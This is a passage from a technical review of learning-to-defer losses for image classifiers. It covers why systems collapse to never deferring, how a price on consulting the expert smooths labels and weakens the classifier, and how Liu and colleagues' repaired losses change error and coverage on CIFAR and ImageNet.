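The clearest case in the literature of a model collapsing to never deferring came from the older mixture-of-experts loss in the same 2020 study. This loss, which goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), multiplies the classifier's loss on each example by the probability of keeping the input, and the expert's loss by the probability of deferring it. The classifier trained separately on ordinary cross-entropy, at the same time and on the same images, so the deferral rule could only choose between two losses it could not change.

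The expert's loss was practically zero after a correct answer and about 2.3 after a wrong one. The classifier's loss shrank towards zero as it memorised the images. Suppose that it has reached 0.01 and that the expert is right on nine of ten similar images. Deferring all ten saves 0.01 on each of the nine, or 0.09 altogether, and adds 2.29 on the tenth. The deferral rule learns to keep all ten, even if the expert would beat the classifier on new images of the same kind. (The figures of 0.01 and nine in ten are invented.)

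The mixture-of-experts system almost never deferred to experts who were perfect on up to seven classes. With experts perfect on eight or nine, it deferred sensibly for a while. Around epoch 100, the best systems classified 46.27% and 40.22% of images themselves, but this share, called coverage, rose to 100% by the end of training. The failure to defer lowered accuracy. With the seven-class expert, the mixture-of-experts system was 90.40% accurate, about what the classifier could achieve alone, while the cross-entropy system reached 96.49%.

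Both systems used a similar network, the same images and 200 epochs, so memorisation alone can't account for the difference. In the mixture-of-experts loss, the benefit of deferring an example is the training loss the classifier still has on it, which vanishes as the classifier memorises the data. In the cross-entropy surrogate, deferral keeps a weight of one on every example the expert got right, however well the classifier is doing. This is probably why the cross-entropy system kept deferring.

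In a related problem, a model can decline to answer but has no expert to defer to. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) gave a network an extra output for abstaining, at a penalty. They put a visible smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. When abstention became available after 20 epochs, the network abstained on all but the easiest training images. Its abstention rate then fell to about 10% between epochs 120 and 150. At the best validation epoch, it abstained on the smudged test images and little else. It began to memorise the training data after a cut in the learning rate at epoch 160.

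Thulasidasan and colleagues used a loss under which training raises an example's abstention score only while the penalty for abstaining is below a threshold. This threshold shrinks as the network's classification loss on that example falls. A memorised example has practically no classification loss left, so any positive penalty makes abstaining the worse choice. However, the penalty also rose every epoch in the experiment, which must account for part of the measured fall in abstention.

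Mozannar and Sontag's account of the mixture-of-experts loss appears to be the only published description of how a learning-to-defer system's coverage changes during training. No published experiment seems to track the deferral rate as the network gets larger. It is plausible that bigger models defer less because they memorise more, but this is an inference from the loss functions.

### Early stopping, regularisation and held-out data

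Early stopping ends training before the network reaches its per-example targets. It would have prevented the collapse in deferral in the mixture-of-experts systems with eight- and nine-class experts if the designers had chosen the stopping point by the accuracy of the whole system. Choosing it by the classifier's validation accuracy would have selected a model that had stopped deferring, because that accuracy kept improving as deferral disappeared. Mozannar and Sontag found that, in their main experiments, early stopping made no difference and training beyond 200 epochs did not reduce test accuracy.

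*Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems* (2021) uses a stricter version, again without an expert. It selects the most accurate epoch among those whose abstention rate on validation data is within 0.1 of a user-chosen target. If the target is well above 0.1, this rules out a collapse in abstention on the validation data, but the user must know roughly the right rate.

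Regularisation makes it harder for a network to fit individual examples. The usual mild amount may not be enough, since Mozannar and Sontag's networks fitted their training data perfectly despite weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Too much regularisation can make the system defer too often. In the extreme case, the network is so constrained that it produces the same outputs for every image. With ten equally common classes and an expert who is right 55% of the time, each label has a weight of 0.1 in the cross-entropy loss and deferral has a weight of 0.55, so the system defers on every image. Stopping training very early could have a similar effect, because the expert's overall reliability is easier to learn than the differences between ten kinds of image.

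Training the deferral rule on held-out data addresses the cause more directly. A classifier's errors on images it did not train on resemble its errors in use, so deferring can reduce the loss again. Mozannar and Sontag suggested separate datasets for the classifier and the deferral rule as a possible fix for the mixture-of-experts collapse, and Soen and colleagues did this in 2026, training the rule on a clean held-out set. But the deferral rule can memorise too. In one of the 2023 cascade experiments, a rule with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units overfitted its held-out training set and did poorly on test images.

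What the rule learns from those held-out cases also matters. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that labelling each sampled case with its best decision, "keep" or "defer", does not give enough information to find the best rule for the population.

For example, suppose that in each of two populations, only the expert is right on a third of the cases, and the input gives no information about which cases these are. Those cases are labelled "defer" and the rest "keep". In the first population, only the classifier is right on the rest, so the best rule keeps every case. In the second, both are right on the rest, so the expert is always right and the best rule defers every case. The labels are the same in both populations, but the +1, −1 and 0 scores from the 2023 cascade method differ, averaging −⅓ in the first and +⅓ in the second.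 A rule trained to imitate the keep-or-defer labels could therefore err in either direction, even on data the model has not memorised.

### Tilting the loss towards deferral

Mozannar and Sontag's other tool is a parameter, α, which multiplies the label term on examples that the expert got right:

$$\ell_{CE}^{\alpha} = -\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\big)\log p_y - \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\log p_\perp .$$

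Setting α = 1 gives the original surrogate. On a memorised example that the expert gets right, the best outputs are α/(1 + α) for the label and 1/(1 + α) for deferral. With α = 0.5, these are one third and two thirds, so the label and deferral no longer tie. A smaller α also reduces the weight that the loss gives to training the classifier on examples the expert gets right.

Setting α below 1 makes the loss inconsistent, so minimising it can lead the system to defer when the classifier is more accurate than the expert. Suppose that the classifier's top label is right 90% of the time, the expert is right 70% of the time, and the expert's errors are independent of the label. With α = 0.5, the top label's weight in the average loss is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.585, while deferral's is 0.7. The system therefore defers, although the classifier is more accurate by 20 percentage points. It would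 defer on this input to any expert who is right more than about 62% of the time. More data does not help, because the model that minimises the loss also defers here.

Values of α above 1 cause the opposite error. With α = 1.2 and an expert who is always right, the label's weight is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and the weight for deferral is 1, so the system keeps an input that it should defer to the expert.

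In Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiments, the inconsistent setting nevertheless did slightly better. The table gives the system's accuracy, and the expert's accuracy on the images the system deferred, in per cent.

| Classes the expert knows | System, α = 1 | System, α = 0.5 | Expert on deferred images, α = 1 | Expert on deferred images, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.41 | 90.92 | 73.65 | 86.44 |
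| 3 | 91.47 | 91.94 | 73.66 | 92.65 |
| 5 | 93.40 | 93.66 | 88.81 | 93.71 |
| 7 | 96.49 | 97.11 | 96.67 | 97.61 |
| 9 | 97.70 | 99.00 | 98.65 | 99.24 |

The simulated experts suit a low α, as Mozannar and Sontag point out. They are either perfect or guessing, so the harmful case of a fairly good expert and a better classifier seldom arises. α also seems to have changed which images went to the expert, and perhaps what the classifier learned, besides any effect on how many images went. If α = 0.5 had only made the system defer more of the same images, the expert's accuracy on deferred images should have fallen and the classifier's accuracy on kept images should have risen, but the reverse happened.

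The largest gain from α came from letting the classifier ignore the cases that the expert could handle, and had nothing to do with memorisation. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 trials on synthetic data with two groups, where the expert was as accurate as possible on one of them, and trained linear models on 1,000 examples each. Setting α = 0 beat the method that trains separate models of the label and the expert by 6.39 points on average, while α = 0.5 and α = 1 only matched that method. A linear model in ten dimensions has little capacity to memorise 1,000 examples.

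In 2022, Verma and Nalisnick kept α at 1 to preserve consistency, and found no need for an equivalent in the one-vs-all loss. To tune α, Mozannar and Sontag recommend training first with α = 1 on about 80% of the training data, fine-tuning on the rest with values between 0 and 10, and picking the best α and deferral threshold on a validation set. The fine-tuning images are new to the network, so some of the benefit may come from the fresh data and the adjusted threshold rather than from α.

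## How a price on asking the expert weakens the classifier

When consulting the expert has a price, both main surrogate losses can make the classifier underfit its training data. In *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* (2022), Harikrishna Narasimhan and colleagues at Google Research traced this underfitting to a term that any price above zero adds to both losses. The term favours giving probability to wrong labels.

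### A reward for every label

The cross-entropy surrogate weights each action by how far its cost falls below an upper limit. When c is zero, the limit can be 1. When c is above zero, deferral costs 1 + c on every example the expert got wrong, so a limit of 1 would give deferral a weight of −c on those examples. The loss would then decrease without bound as the defer probability approached zero, and training could keep lowering it without learning anything about the labels.

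To keep every weight at zero or above, Narasimhan and colleagues raise the limit to 1 + c, which adds c to the weight of every action. The true label now has weight 1 + c, each wrong label has weight c, and deferral has weight 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise:

$$\ell_{CE}^{c} = -\log p_y \;-\; c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp .$$

Without the middle term, this is the surrogate for c = 0. The middle term covers all K labels, right and wrong, and for a given defer probability it is lowest when the labels all have the same probability.

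A term of this kind is a form of label smoothing, which researchers often add on purpose. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the true label and 0 on the others. Label smoothing spreads a fraction ε of that probability evenly over all K labels, so each wrong label has a target of ε/K and the true label has the rest. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues proposed it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to make networks less confident, and *MaxSup* (2025) still describes its purpose that way. With ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Mild smoothing can therefore help, but a price on asking usually adds far more smoothing than this.

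### How far the gap shrinks

Averaged over labels and expert answers, the weight on label k is $\eta_k(x) + c$ and the weight on deferral is a(x). The weights sum to 1 + Kc + a(x), and the best outputs are again proportional to them:

$$p_k^* = \frac{\eta_k(x)+c}{1+Kc+a(x)}, \qquad p_\perp^* = \frac{a(x)}{1+Kc+a(x)} .$$

The effect is easiest to see on an input where the expert is always wrong. Then a(x) = 0, deferral has no probability, and the best output for label k is

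$$p_k^* = \frac{\eta_k(x)+c}{1+Kc} .$$

Suppose there are 100 classes, c = 0.2 and the label is certain. The denominator is 21, so the output is 1.2/21 = 0.057 for the true class and 0.2/21 = 0.0095 for each of the 99 wrong classes. With no price, these outputs would be 1 and 0. The price therefore shrinks the gap between the true class and each wrong class from 1 to 0.048, and the wrong classes together have 94% of the probability.

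We can also express this as an amount of ordinary label smoothing. Setting ε/K equal to the rivals' output gives ε = Kc/(1 + Kc). The table applies both formulas at c = 0.2, again for a certain label and an expert who is always wrong. (These are worked examples, not published results.)

| Classes | Output for the true class | Output for each rival | Gap | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.29 |
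| 10 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.0095 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.995 |

With 100 classes, the price of asking would have to be 1/900 of the penalty for an error to give the usual ε of 0.1. Any price a hospital considered worth including would probably be much higher.

### Why the decisions are still right in theory

Adding the price c to every label keeps the labels in the same order, so the most probable label still has the highest class output. It also raises every label by c relative to deferral, so the model defers when a(x) is at least the highest η plus c, which is the optimal rule.

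In the earlier example, the input has label probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 70% of the time. At c = 0.2, the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for the labels and 0.7 for deferral, which give outputs of 0.348, 0.217, 0.130 and 0.304. The system keeps the input, which is the right decision for this value of c. Adding 97 labels that are never correct doesn't change the decision, but those labels receive 89% of the probability, so the outputs for the top label and deferral fall to 0.037 and 0.032.

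So the proof of consistency still holds, since it concerns only which output is highest at the exact minimum. The difficulty is getting close enough to that minimum. Narasimhan and colleagues argue that with a finite sample, a model can easily confuse the true label with another when the gap between their outputs is small. An error of 0.03 in each output can't change which is higher when the gap is 1, but it can when the gap is 0.048. The gap between deferral and the top label shrinks by the same factor, so errors in the outputs could also make the model defer too often or too rarely.

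Scarce data alone is probably not enough to cause such swaps. If a model could choose its outputs separately for each kind of input, the loss would add c equally to every label's share of the examples, and the most common label in the sample would still rank highest among the labels, as it would with no price. The swaps must come from fitting all the inputs with one limited set of weights, or from training that stops before reaching the loss's minimum.

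The gap in scores also matters, because a network picks the label with the highest score. When the label is certain, the ideal gap between the true label's score and a rival's is log((1 + c)/c), which is 1.79 at c = 0.2, regardless of the number of classes. With no price, the ideal gap has no upper limit, and training keeps widening it. The price therefore caps the safety margin in the scores at a modest value. Adding classes doesn't lower that cap, but it adds rivals that might outscore the true label by mistake.

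Not all consistent losses have this weakness. Narasimhan and colleagues point to an older consistent loss by Lee, Lin and Wahba that suits a non-zero price, and under which the gap between the ideal scores does not vanish as classes are added. However, this loss is not differentiable everywhere, and it requires the scores to sum to zero.

### The same term in the one-vs-all loss

Verma and Nalisnick defined their one-vs-all loss only for c = 0. Putting a price straight into it would again give deferral a weight of −c when the expert is wrong, so Narasimhan and colleagues extended it with the same upper limit of 1 + c:

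$$\ell_{OvA}^{c} = (1+c)\,\phi(g_y) + \sum_{k\neq y}\big[\phi(-g_k)+c\,\phi(g_k)\big] + \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\phi(g_\perp) + (\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}+c)\,\phi(-g_\perp).$$

The smoothing comes from the term $c\,\phi(g_k)$, which adds a "yes" with weight c for each wrong label, where the loss previously had only a "no". The ideal sigmoids become (η_k + c)/(1 + c) for the labels and a/(1 + c) for deferral, and the highest score still gives the optimal decision.

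When the label is certain and c = 0.2, the ideal sigmoid is 1 for the true class and 0.167 for each other class. The gap is 0.83 for any number of classes, whereas with cross-entropy it shrinks as classes are added. Narasimhan and colleagues found that this loss underfits too, and a shrinking gap can't explain that.

A better explanation for both losses may be that most of the evidence for each class becomes false. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, one of which is dolphins. At c = 0.2, photographs of dolphins contribute 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012 to the average weight on "dolphin", and photographs of everything else contribute 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Real dolphins therefore supply under 6% of the total. With ten classes, the share would be 40%, and with no price it is always 100%. The false evidence is spread evenly and would cancel out in a perfect fit, but a network has to find the real pattern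 underneath it. (This is an inference from the formulas, not something the paper tested.)

### The tighter limit in the original loss

Narasimhan and colleagues use one upper limit for every example, for simplicity. The original loss by Mozannar and Sontag takes the highest cost on each example separately, as Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge, crediting Mozannar with pointing out the difference. Smoothing then appears only on examples that the expert got wrong, where the weights are the same as in the 2022 version:

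$$-\log p_y \;-\; c\,\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;-\; (1-c)\,\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\perp .$$

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, worked out the effect on the gap. The difference between the best outputs for the most probable label and a rival is the difference in their true probabilities, divided by

$$1 + (1-c)\,a(x) + Kc\,(1-a(x)).$$

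The number of classes now matters only in proportion to how often the expert is wrong. The next table gives the gap for a certain label with 100 classes, using this formula and the earlier ones.

| Expert's accuracy | No price | c = 0.2, one limit for all examples | c = 0.2, limit set per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.047 | 0.088 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.046 | 0.27 |
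| 100% | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.56 |

The tighter limit protects the classifier where the expert is reliable, but gives little or no protection where the expert is usually wrong, which is where the system depends most on its classifier. So the original loss is better than the 2022 version suggests, but it still has the problem.

Liu and colleagues' formula covers the asymmetric softmax loss as well as cross-entropy and one-vs-all, so better calibration does not avoid the problem. In their version of one-vs-all, the gap between ideal sigmoids does shrink as classes are added, because each extra "yes" for one label comes with an extra "no" for all the others. Their one-vs-all experiments therefore do not directly test the extension that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed.

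### Training the classifier at different prices

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-8, on CIFAR-100 with their version of the cross-entropy surrogate, using a larger network, ResNet-32, as the expert. They varied c from 0 to 1, trained a new classifier for each value, and measured its accuracy on training and test images. They published the results only as curves, but they report that training accuracy fell significantly as c rose, so the classifier was underfitting rather than memorising the training images.

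They also found that the entropy of the predicted label probabilities rose steadily with c, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (equal probability on every label). High entropy can occur even with perfect training. By the formula above, the exact minimiser at c = 0.2 has an entropy of about 0.99 on an image whose label is certain. But it would still rank the right label first, so the evidence of a fault is the fall in training accuracy.

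Checks in the paper's supplementary material show that the gap between the true label and its strongest rival shrank as c rose, in both scores and probabilities. Training accuracy also fell under the one-vs-all loss, and its gaps changed more abruptly as soon as c was above zero. On CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes, the trend was similar but the damage was milder, as the theory predicts.

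Another experiment separates the effect of the deferral cost from that of the smoothing. Narasimhan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with a deferral cost of c alone, as if the expert never made mistakes. No action then has a cost above 1, so wrong labels have no weight and the loss is $-\log p_y - (1-c)\log p_\perp$. Training accuracy did not fall as c rose. A deferral cost therefore does not harm the classifier when it doesn't smooth the wrong labels, although this experiment also removed the expert's errors from the loss.

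The weakened classifier also made complete systems worse. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with experts trained on only some of the classes, systems trained with either surrogate did significantly worse at high prices than the same small network trained in the ordinary way and never allowed to defer. When the price is high, the best system classifies most inputs itself, so it relies most on its classifier when the smoothing is strongest. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore left the price out of the classifier's training and applied it afterwards.

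A larger network than the eight-layer ResNet-8 had the same problem. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used a 28-layer network on CIFAR-100, with the per-example limit and a simulated expert who was right 94% or 75% of the time on half the classes and guessed on the rest. The classifier's error rose sharply with the price for all three surrogates, though less sharply on CIFAR-10. With the 94% expert, the target loss of the cross-entropy system rose from 22.2 per 100 cases at c = 0.1 to 35.3 at c = 0.4, while a version without the smoothing rose only from 20.6 to 24.4. Some increase is natural because the target loss includes the price of each consultation, but smoothing probably accounts for most of the difference between the two versions at c = 0.4.

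## Whether a weakened classifier defers less or more

A system whose classifier underfits could defer either less or more. The penalty for asking the expert, which causes the underfitting, also favours the labels over deferral. But a weak classifier makes the expert's help more valuable, so a good deferral rule would defer more. An underfitting classifier also makes mistakes on its training data, so deferring can lower the training loss, whereas a classifier that memorises the data leaves no training errors for the expert to correct.

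### How flattening affects the choice to defer

The general recipe for turning a classification loss into a deferral loss comes from *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022). In 2024, Liu and colleagues wrote out the version with a price, which covers cross-entropy, one-vs-all and asymmetric softmax in one formula. Let Ψ(g, k) be the base loss for scores g when the right answer is k. Then

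$$\ell_\Psi = \Psi(g,y) + c\,\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Psi(g,k) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\Psi(g,\perp).$$

The middle term is the smoothing. On average, label k has a weight of $\eta_k + c(1-a)$ and deferral has a weight of $(1-c)a$. Subtracting the best label's weight from deferral's leaves $a - c - \max_k\eta_k$, which is exactly the benefit of deferring. With cross-entropy, the ideal outputs therefore differ by

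$$p_\perp^*-\max_k p_k^* = \frac{a-c-\max_k\eta_k}{1+(1-c)a+Kc(1-a)} .$$

The sign is always right, but the same denominator also shrinks the gaps between labels. The table shows the calculation for two invented inputs with K = 100 and c = 0.2.

| | Input to keep | Input to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top label | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expert's accuracy | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Gap before dividing | 0.6 | 0.35 |
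| Denominator | 11.4 | 2.76 |
| Gap between ideal outputs | 0.053 | 0.127 |
| Gap between ideal scores | 0.92 | 0.62 |

As with the gaps between labels, the flattening is worst where the expert is poor, and the system should keep most of those inputs. If training gets the gap between the outputs wrong by 0.08, the system may hand over the first input needlessly, but it will still hand over the second. This suggests that the fault makes the system defer too often.

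The last row of the table supports the opposite conclusion. The difference between two ideal scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, so the large denominator cancels. An error of 0.7 in the scores could make the system keep the second input, which it should hand over, but could not make it hand over the first. So the formula does not predict whether a weakened classifier defers less or more unless we also know what kind of errors remain after training.

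Whether a weakened classifier defers more or less can also depend on the expert. A very weak network might give the same outputs for every CIFAR-100 image, with a probability of 0.01 for each label. At c = 0.4, it defers if the expert's overall accuracy is above 41%. An expert who is right 94% of the time on half the classes and guesses on the rest is 47.5% accurate overall, so the network defers every image. If the 94% is lowered to 75%, the overall accuracy is 38%, and the network defers nothing. Both decisions are correct for a classifier this weak.

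### Rewarding only the leading label

Liu and colleagues removed the smoothing after noticing that most of it is redundant. The system only has to compare the expert with the most probable label to decide whether to defer. Only that label needs the allowance of c(1 − a) that the price creates, but the old loss gives the same allowance to all K labels.

Nobody knows the most probable label during training, so the new loss uses the label that the model currently ranks first:

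$$\tilde\ell_\Psi = \Psi(g,y) + c\,\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\min_{k\le K}\Psi(g,k) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\Psi(g,\perp).$$

The base loss is smallest for the highest-scoring label. When the expert is wrong, training therefore adds a reward of weight c for that label only, whether or not it is the true label.

If the favourite is the most probable label, the weights sum to 1 + c + (1 − 2c)a, which does not depend on the number of classes. In the table's example, the gap between the ideal outputs grows from 0.053 to 0.40 for the input to keep and from 0.127 to 0.20 for the input to hand over. The gap between the ideal scores for deferral and the top label stays the same, because neither weight changes. The repair removes the false evidence for the other 99 labels. For the first input, that evidence had a combined weight of 9.9, compared with 1.0 for the top label.

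The loss is consistent even though it rewards the model's own guess. At any given input, it equals the lowest of K simpler losses, each of which always gives the extra reward to one fixed label, so its minimum is the lowest of their K minima. Liu and colleagues prove that this lowest minimum belongs to the loss that rewards the most probable label. In the earlier example with label probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an expert who is right 70% of the time and c = 0.2, the cross-entropy minima are 1.97, 2.01 and 2.07. A model that reaches the lowest one ranks the right label first and makes the right decision about deferring.

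The proof covers the three base losses but not every consistent loss. It also assumes that training finds the lowest minimum, and the formula suggests a way for training to miss it. Suppose the two leading labels have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, the expert is right 20% of the time and c = 0.2. The allowance is then 0.16. If the model ranks the second label first, that label's weight becomes 0.51, which is more than 0.45, so the loss does not push the model to correct the ranking. This can happen only when the two labels' probabilities differ by less than c(1 − a), which limits the loss of accuracy. The deferral rule then compares the expert with the label the model would name, so the system may defer more often than an ideal one would, which is appropriate given the classifier it has.

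Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the excess target loss that grows with the square root of the excess surrogate loss. For the classifier's own errors, the bound is proportional to the excess surrogate loss. It is tighter on inputs where the expert is less accurate, which are also the inputs where the old loss does the most damage.

The same method does not carry over to choosing between several experts. There, the ordinary cross-entropy loss adds a deferral term for every expert who is right, so the more experts are right, the smaller the true label's share of the probability. In 2026, Liu and colleagues considered a loss that rewards only the expert with the highest defer score, and only if that expert is right. If a wrong expert's score overtakes that of a right one at the top, the reward disappears and the loss jumps. This does not happen with labels, because the old and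 new top-scoring labels have equal losses at the point where they switch. Their solution, PiCCE, rewards the highest-scoring expert among those who are right.

### What the repair did to coverage

In their 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues tested four deferral penalties from 0.1 to 0.4. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results with the simulated 94% and 75% experts at the lowest and highest penalties, averaged over five runs. System error is the target loss per 100 cases.

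| Expert and price | Base loss | Old loss: error | Old loss: coverage, % | Repaired loss: error | Repaired loss: coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, c = 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 22.18 | 80.18 | 20.56 | 81.03 |
| | One-vs-all | 24.69 | 76.16 | 22.86 | 88.92 |
| | Asymmetric softmax | 22.11 | 78.02 | 21.71 | 92.66 |
| 94%, c = 0.4 | Cross-entropy | 35.32 | 87.12 | 24.41 | 88.06 |
| | One-vs-all | 50.65 | 74.89 | 25.20 | 92.36 |
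| | Asymmetric softmax | 35.11 | 86.97 | 23.42 | 97.79 |
| 75%, c = 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 22.97 | 89.76 | 22.82 | 84.49 |
| | One-vs-all | 25.91 | 87.17 | 23.62 | 91.97 |
| | Asymmetric softmax | 23.14 | 84.69 | 23.04 | 96.48 |
| 75%, c = 0.4 | Cross-entropy | 33.27 | 94.12 | 25.62 | 89.31 |
| | One-vs-all | 49.51 | 77.66 | 24.82 | 96.02 |
| | Asymmetric softmax | 32.80 | 94.16 | 24.04 | 98.82 |

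The largest change came with one-vs-all, the 94% expert and c = 0.4, where the repair raised coverage from 74.89% to 92.36% and cut the system error from 50.65 to 25.20. The system deferred more often with the faulty classifier than it would have with a sound one. But the penalty for consulting the expert accounted for only 10.0 points of the error before the repair and 3.1 after it. The other 18 points of the improvement came from fewer mistakes by the classifier or the expert.

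It is less clear that the faulty system deferred too often for the classifier it had. If the expert knew the classes of all the deferred images, each deferral added 0.46 to the loss on average, and the classifier must have been wrong on 52% of the images it kept. Deferring would then have been about as good as keeping. If all the deferred images came from classes unfamiliar to the expert, each deferral added 1.39, the classifier was wrong on only 21% of the images it kept, and most of the deferrals were probably harmful. The actual mix was between these extremes. The classifier's own error rose sharply with the penalty for deferring, which suggests that the mix was closer to the first case.

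With cross-entropy and the 75% expert, the repair instead lowered coverage at c = 0.4, from 94.12% to 89.31%, and cut the system error from 33.27 to 25.62. The faulty system had therefore deferred less. We would expect this if underfitting led to too little deferral, but the comparison doesn't prove that 94.12% coverage was too high. Even on classes the expert knows, deferring at c = 0.4 is worthwhile only where the classifier is right less than 35% of the time. The other two repaired systems had coverage of 96.02% and 98.82%, with slightly lower errors than repaired cross-entropy. So the repaired cross-entropy system may have deferred too much, while the faulty one may have deferred too little for its weaker classifier.

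Liu and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with an expert who was right 94% of the time on five classes. They did this with and without data augmentation, to vary the difficulty. Across both datasets, there are 48 pairs of old and repaired systems. The old loss had the higher system error in 47 of them, and the exception was a difference of only 0.03 points. It had lower coverage in 36:

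| Base loss | Pairs | Old loss deferred more | Old loss deferred less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric softmax | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| One-vs-all | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 16 | 5 | 11 |

These counts are calculated from the published averages. Whether deferral rises or falls therefore seems to depend more on the base loss than on whether the classifier underfits. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher coverage after the repair as fewer needless deferrals. They note that cross-entropy is an exception because earlier studies also found that it had low coverage. That tendency explains why repaired cross-entropy still defers a lot, but not why the faulty version usually defers less than the repaired one.

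One of the five pairs in which the old cross-entropy loss deferred more is unreliable. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation at c = 0.2, its published coverage is 63.06%, with a standard error of 36.17. Five percentages cannot have a standard error above about 24.5, so 36.17 must be a standard deviation or a misprint. Even a standard deviation that large is hard to reconcile with the system error of 23.41, which has a standard error of 0.09, because any runs that deferred nearly everything would have had errors close to 68. In the other four pairs, coverage differed by about one percentage point or less.

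A few of the opposite results are also uncertain. With the 75% expert at c = 0.1, the old cross-entropy loss had 5.27 points more coverage than the repaired one, but its standard error was 5.46.

The systems that came closest to never deferring had *repaired* classifiers. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the system trained with repaired asymmetric softmax classified 99.33% of the images without deferring at c = 0.2 and 99.98% at c = 0.4, compared with 93.87% and 97.51% for the old loss. The repaired systems also had lower errors, at 24.30 compared with 27.92 for c = 0.2 and 24.43 compared with 32.32 for c = 0.4.

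It's hard to tell whether this was a never-defer collapse. At c = 0.2, deferring an image from a class the expert knows is worthwhile if the classifier is less than 74% likely to be right, and a classifier with an error rate of about 24% probably has many such images. But the expert knew only the first five classes, which include cats and cars but not dogs or trucks. If the classifier can't distinguish a cat from a dog in an image, it also can't predict whether the expert will recognise it. Deferring might therefore not have helped on many of the images the classifier couldn't classify reliably.

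### Later results with several experts

In 2026, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when several experts, rather than a price, caused the underfitting. They compared the ordinary cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses with their PiCCE versions on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and two image datasets with answers from real experts. In their main results, the ordinary loss had lower coverage in all 56 comparisons and higher system error in 55. With eight real experts on the MiceBone dataset, the model trained with ordinary cross-entropy kept 43.62% of the images with an error of 16.72%, while the model trained with the PiCCE version kept 60.72% with an error of 13.35%.

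Models trained with cross-entropy usually deferred less when a price weakened the classifier, but they deferred more when additional experts weakened it. Underfitting alone therefore does not determine whether a model defers less or more, even for a single base loss.

Extra deferrals also explain only a small part of the increase in error. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues increased the number of simulated dog experts from four to 20, each with a different speciality. The ordinary one-vs-all system's error rose from 45.77% to 66.56%, although its coverage fell only from 88.45% to 83.90%. Even if every additional deferral had been a mistake, those mistakes would account for less than five of the 21 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply as experts were added, which probably explains most of the rest.

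One-vs-all training could also make a system defer too little. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* illustrates this with three classes whose sigmoids are 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69 partway through training, and an expert whose estimated accuracy is 0.70. The system keeps the input because 0.77 is the highest score. But the class estimates sum to 2.19, so they can't all be right. Valid probabilities for the same ambiguous input might be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the system would then defer.

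The same paper tested this concern with 16 classes, 24 experts and no penalty for deferring. On 65% of the inputs, the label was random and the best expert was 99% accurate. On the rest, the input almost determined the label and the experts were nearly useless. The one-vs-all system's error rate was 29.4 percentage points above that of the best possible system. That gap could come from keeping about half of the inputs it should have deferred or from deferring almost nine tenths of the inputs it should have kept, so the excess error alone doesn't confirm that the system deferred too little.

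### Similar coverage, different cases

With the 94% expert at c = 0.4, the old cross-entropy system kept 87.12% of the CIFAR-100 images and the repaired one kept 88.06%. Someone monitoring only the deferral rate would barely notice a difference between them, but their errors were 35.32 and 24.41. Deferral fees account for less than half a point of the gap in error. The rest could come from a better classifier, deferring different images, or both.

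Label smoothing can make a classifier worse at choosing which predictions to reject in settings with no expert to defer to. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and let them reject the predictions they were least sure about. Smoothing sometimes made the models slightly more accurate when they answered everything. But when they could reject more of their predictions, the smoothed models made more errors on the ones they accepted than models trained without smoothing.

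During training, label smoothing of strength ε adds an average downward push of ε(q − 1/K) to the top label's score, where q is the probability that the label is right and K is the number of classes. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right, but only 0.03 for one that is 30% likely to be right. Smoothing therefore lowers the model's confidence most on the predictions most likely to be right, which makes good and bad predictions harder to tell apart.

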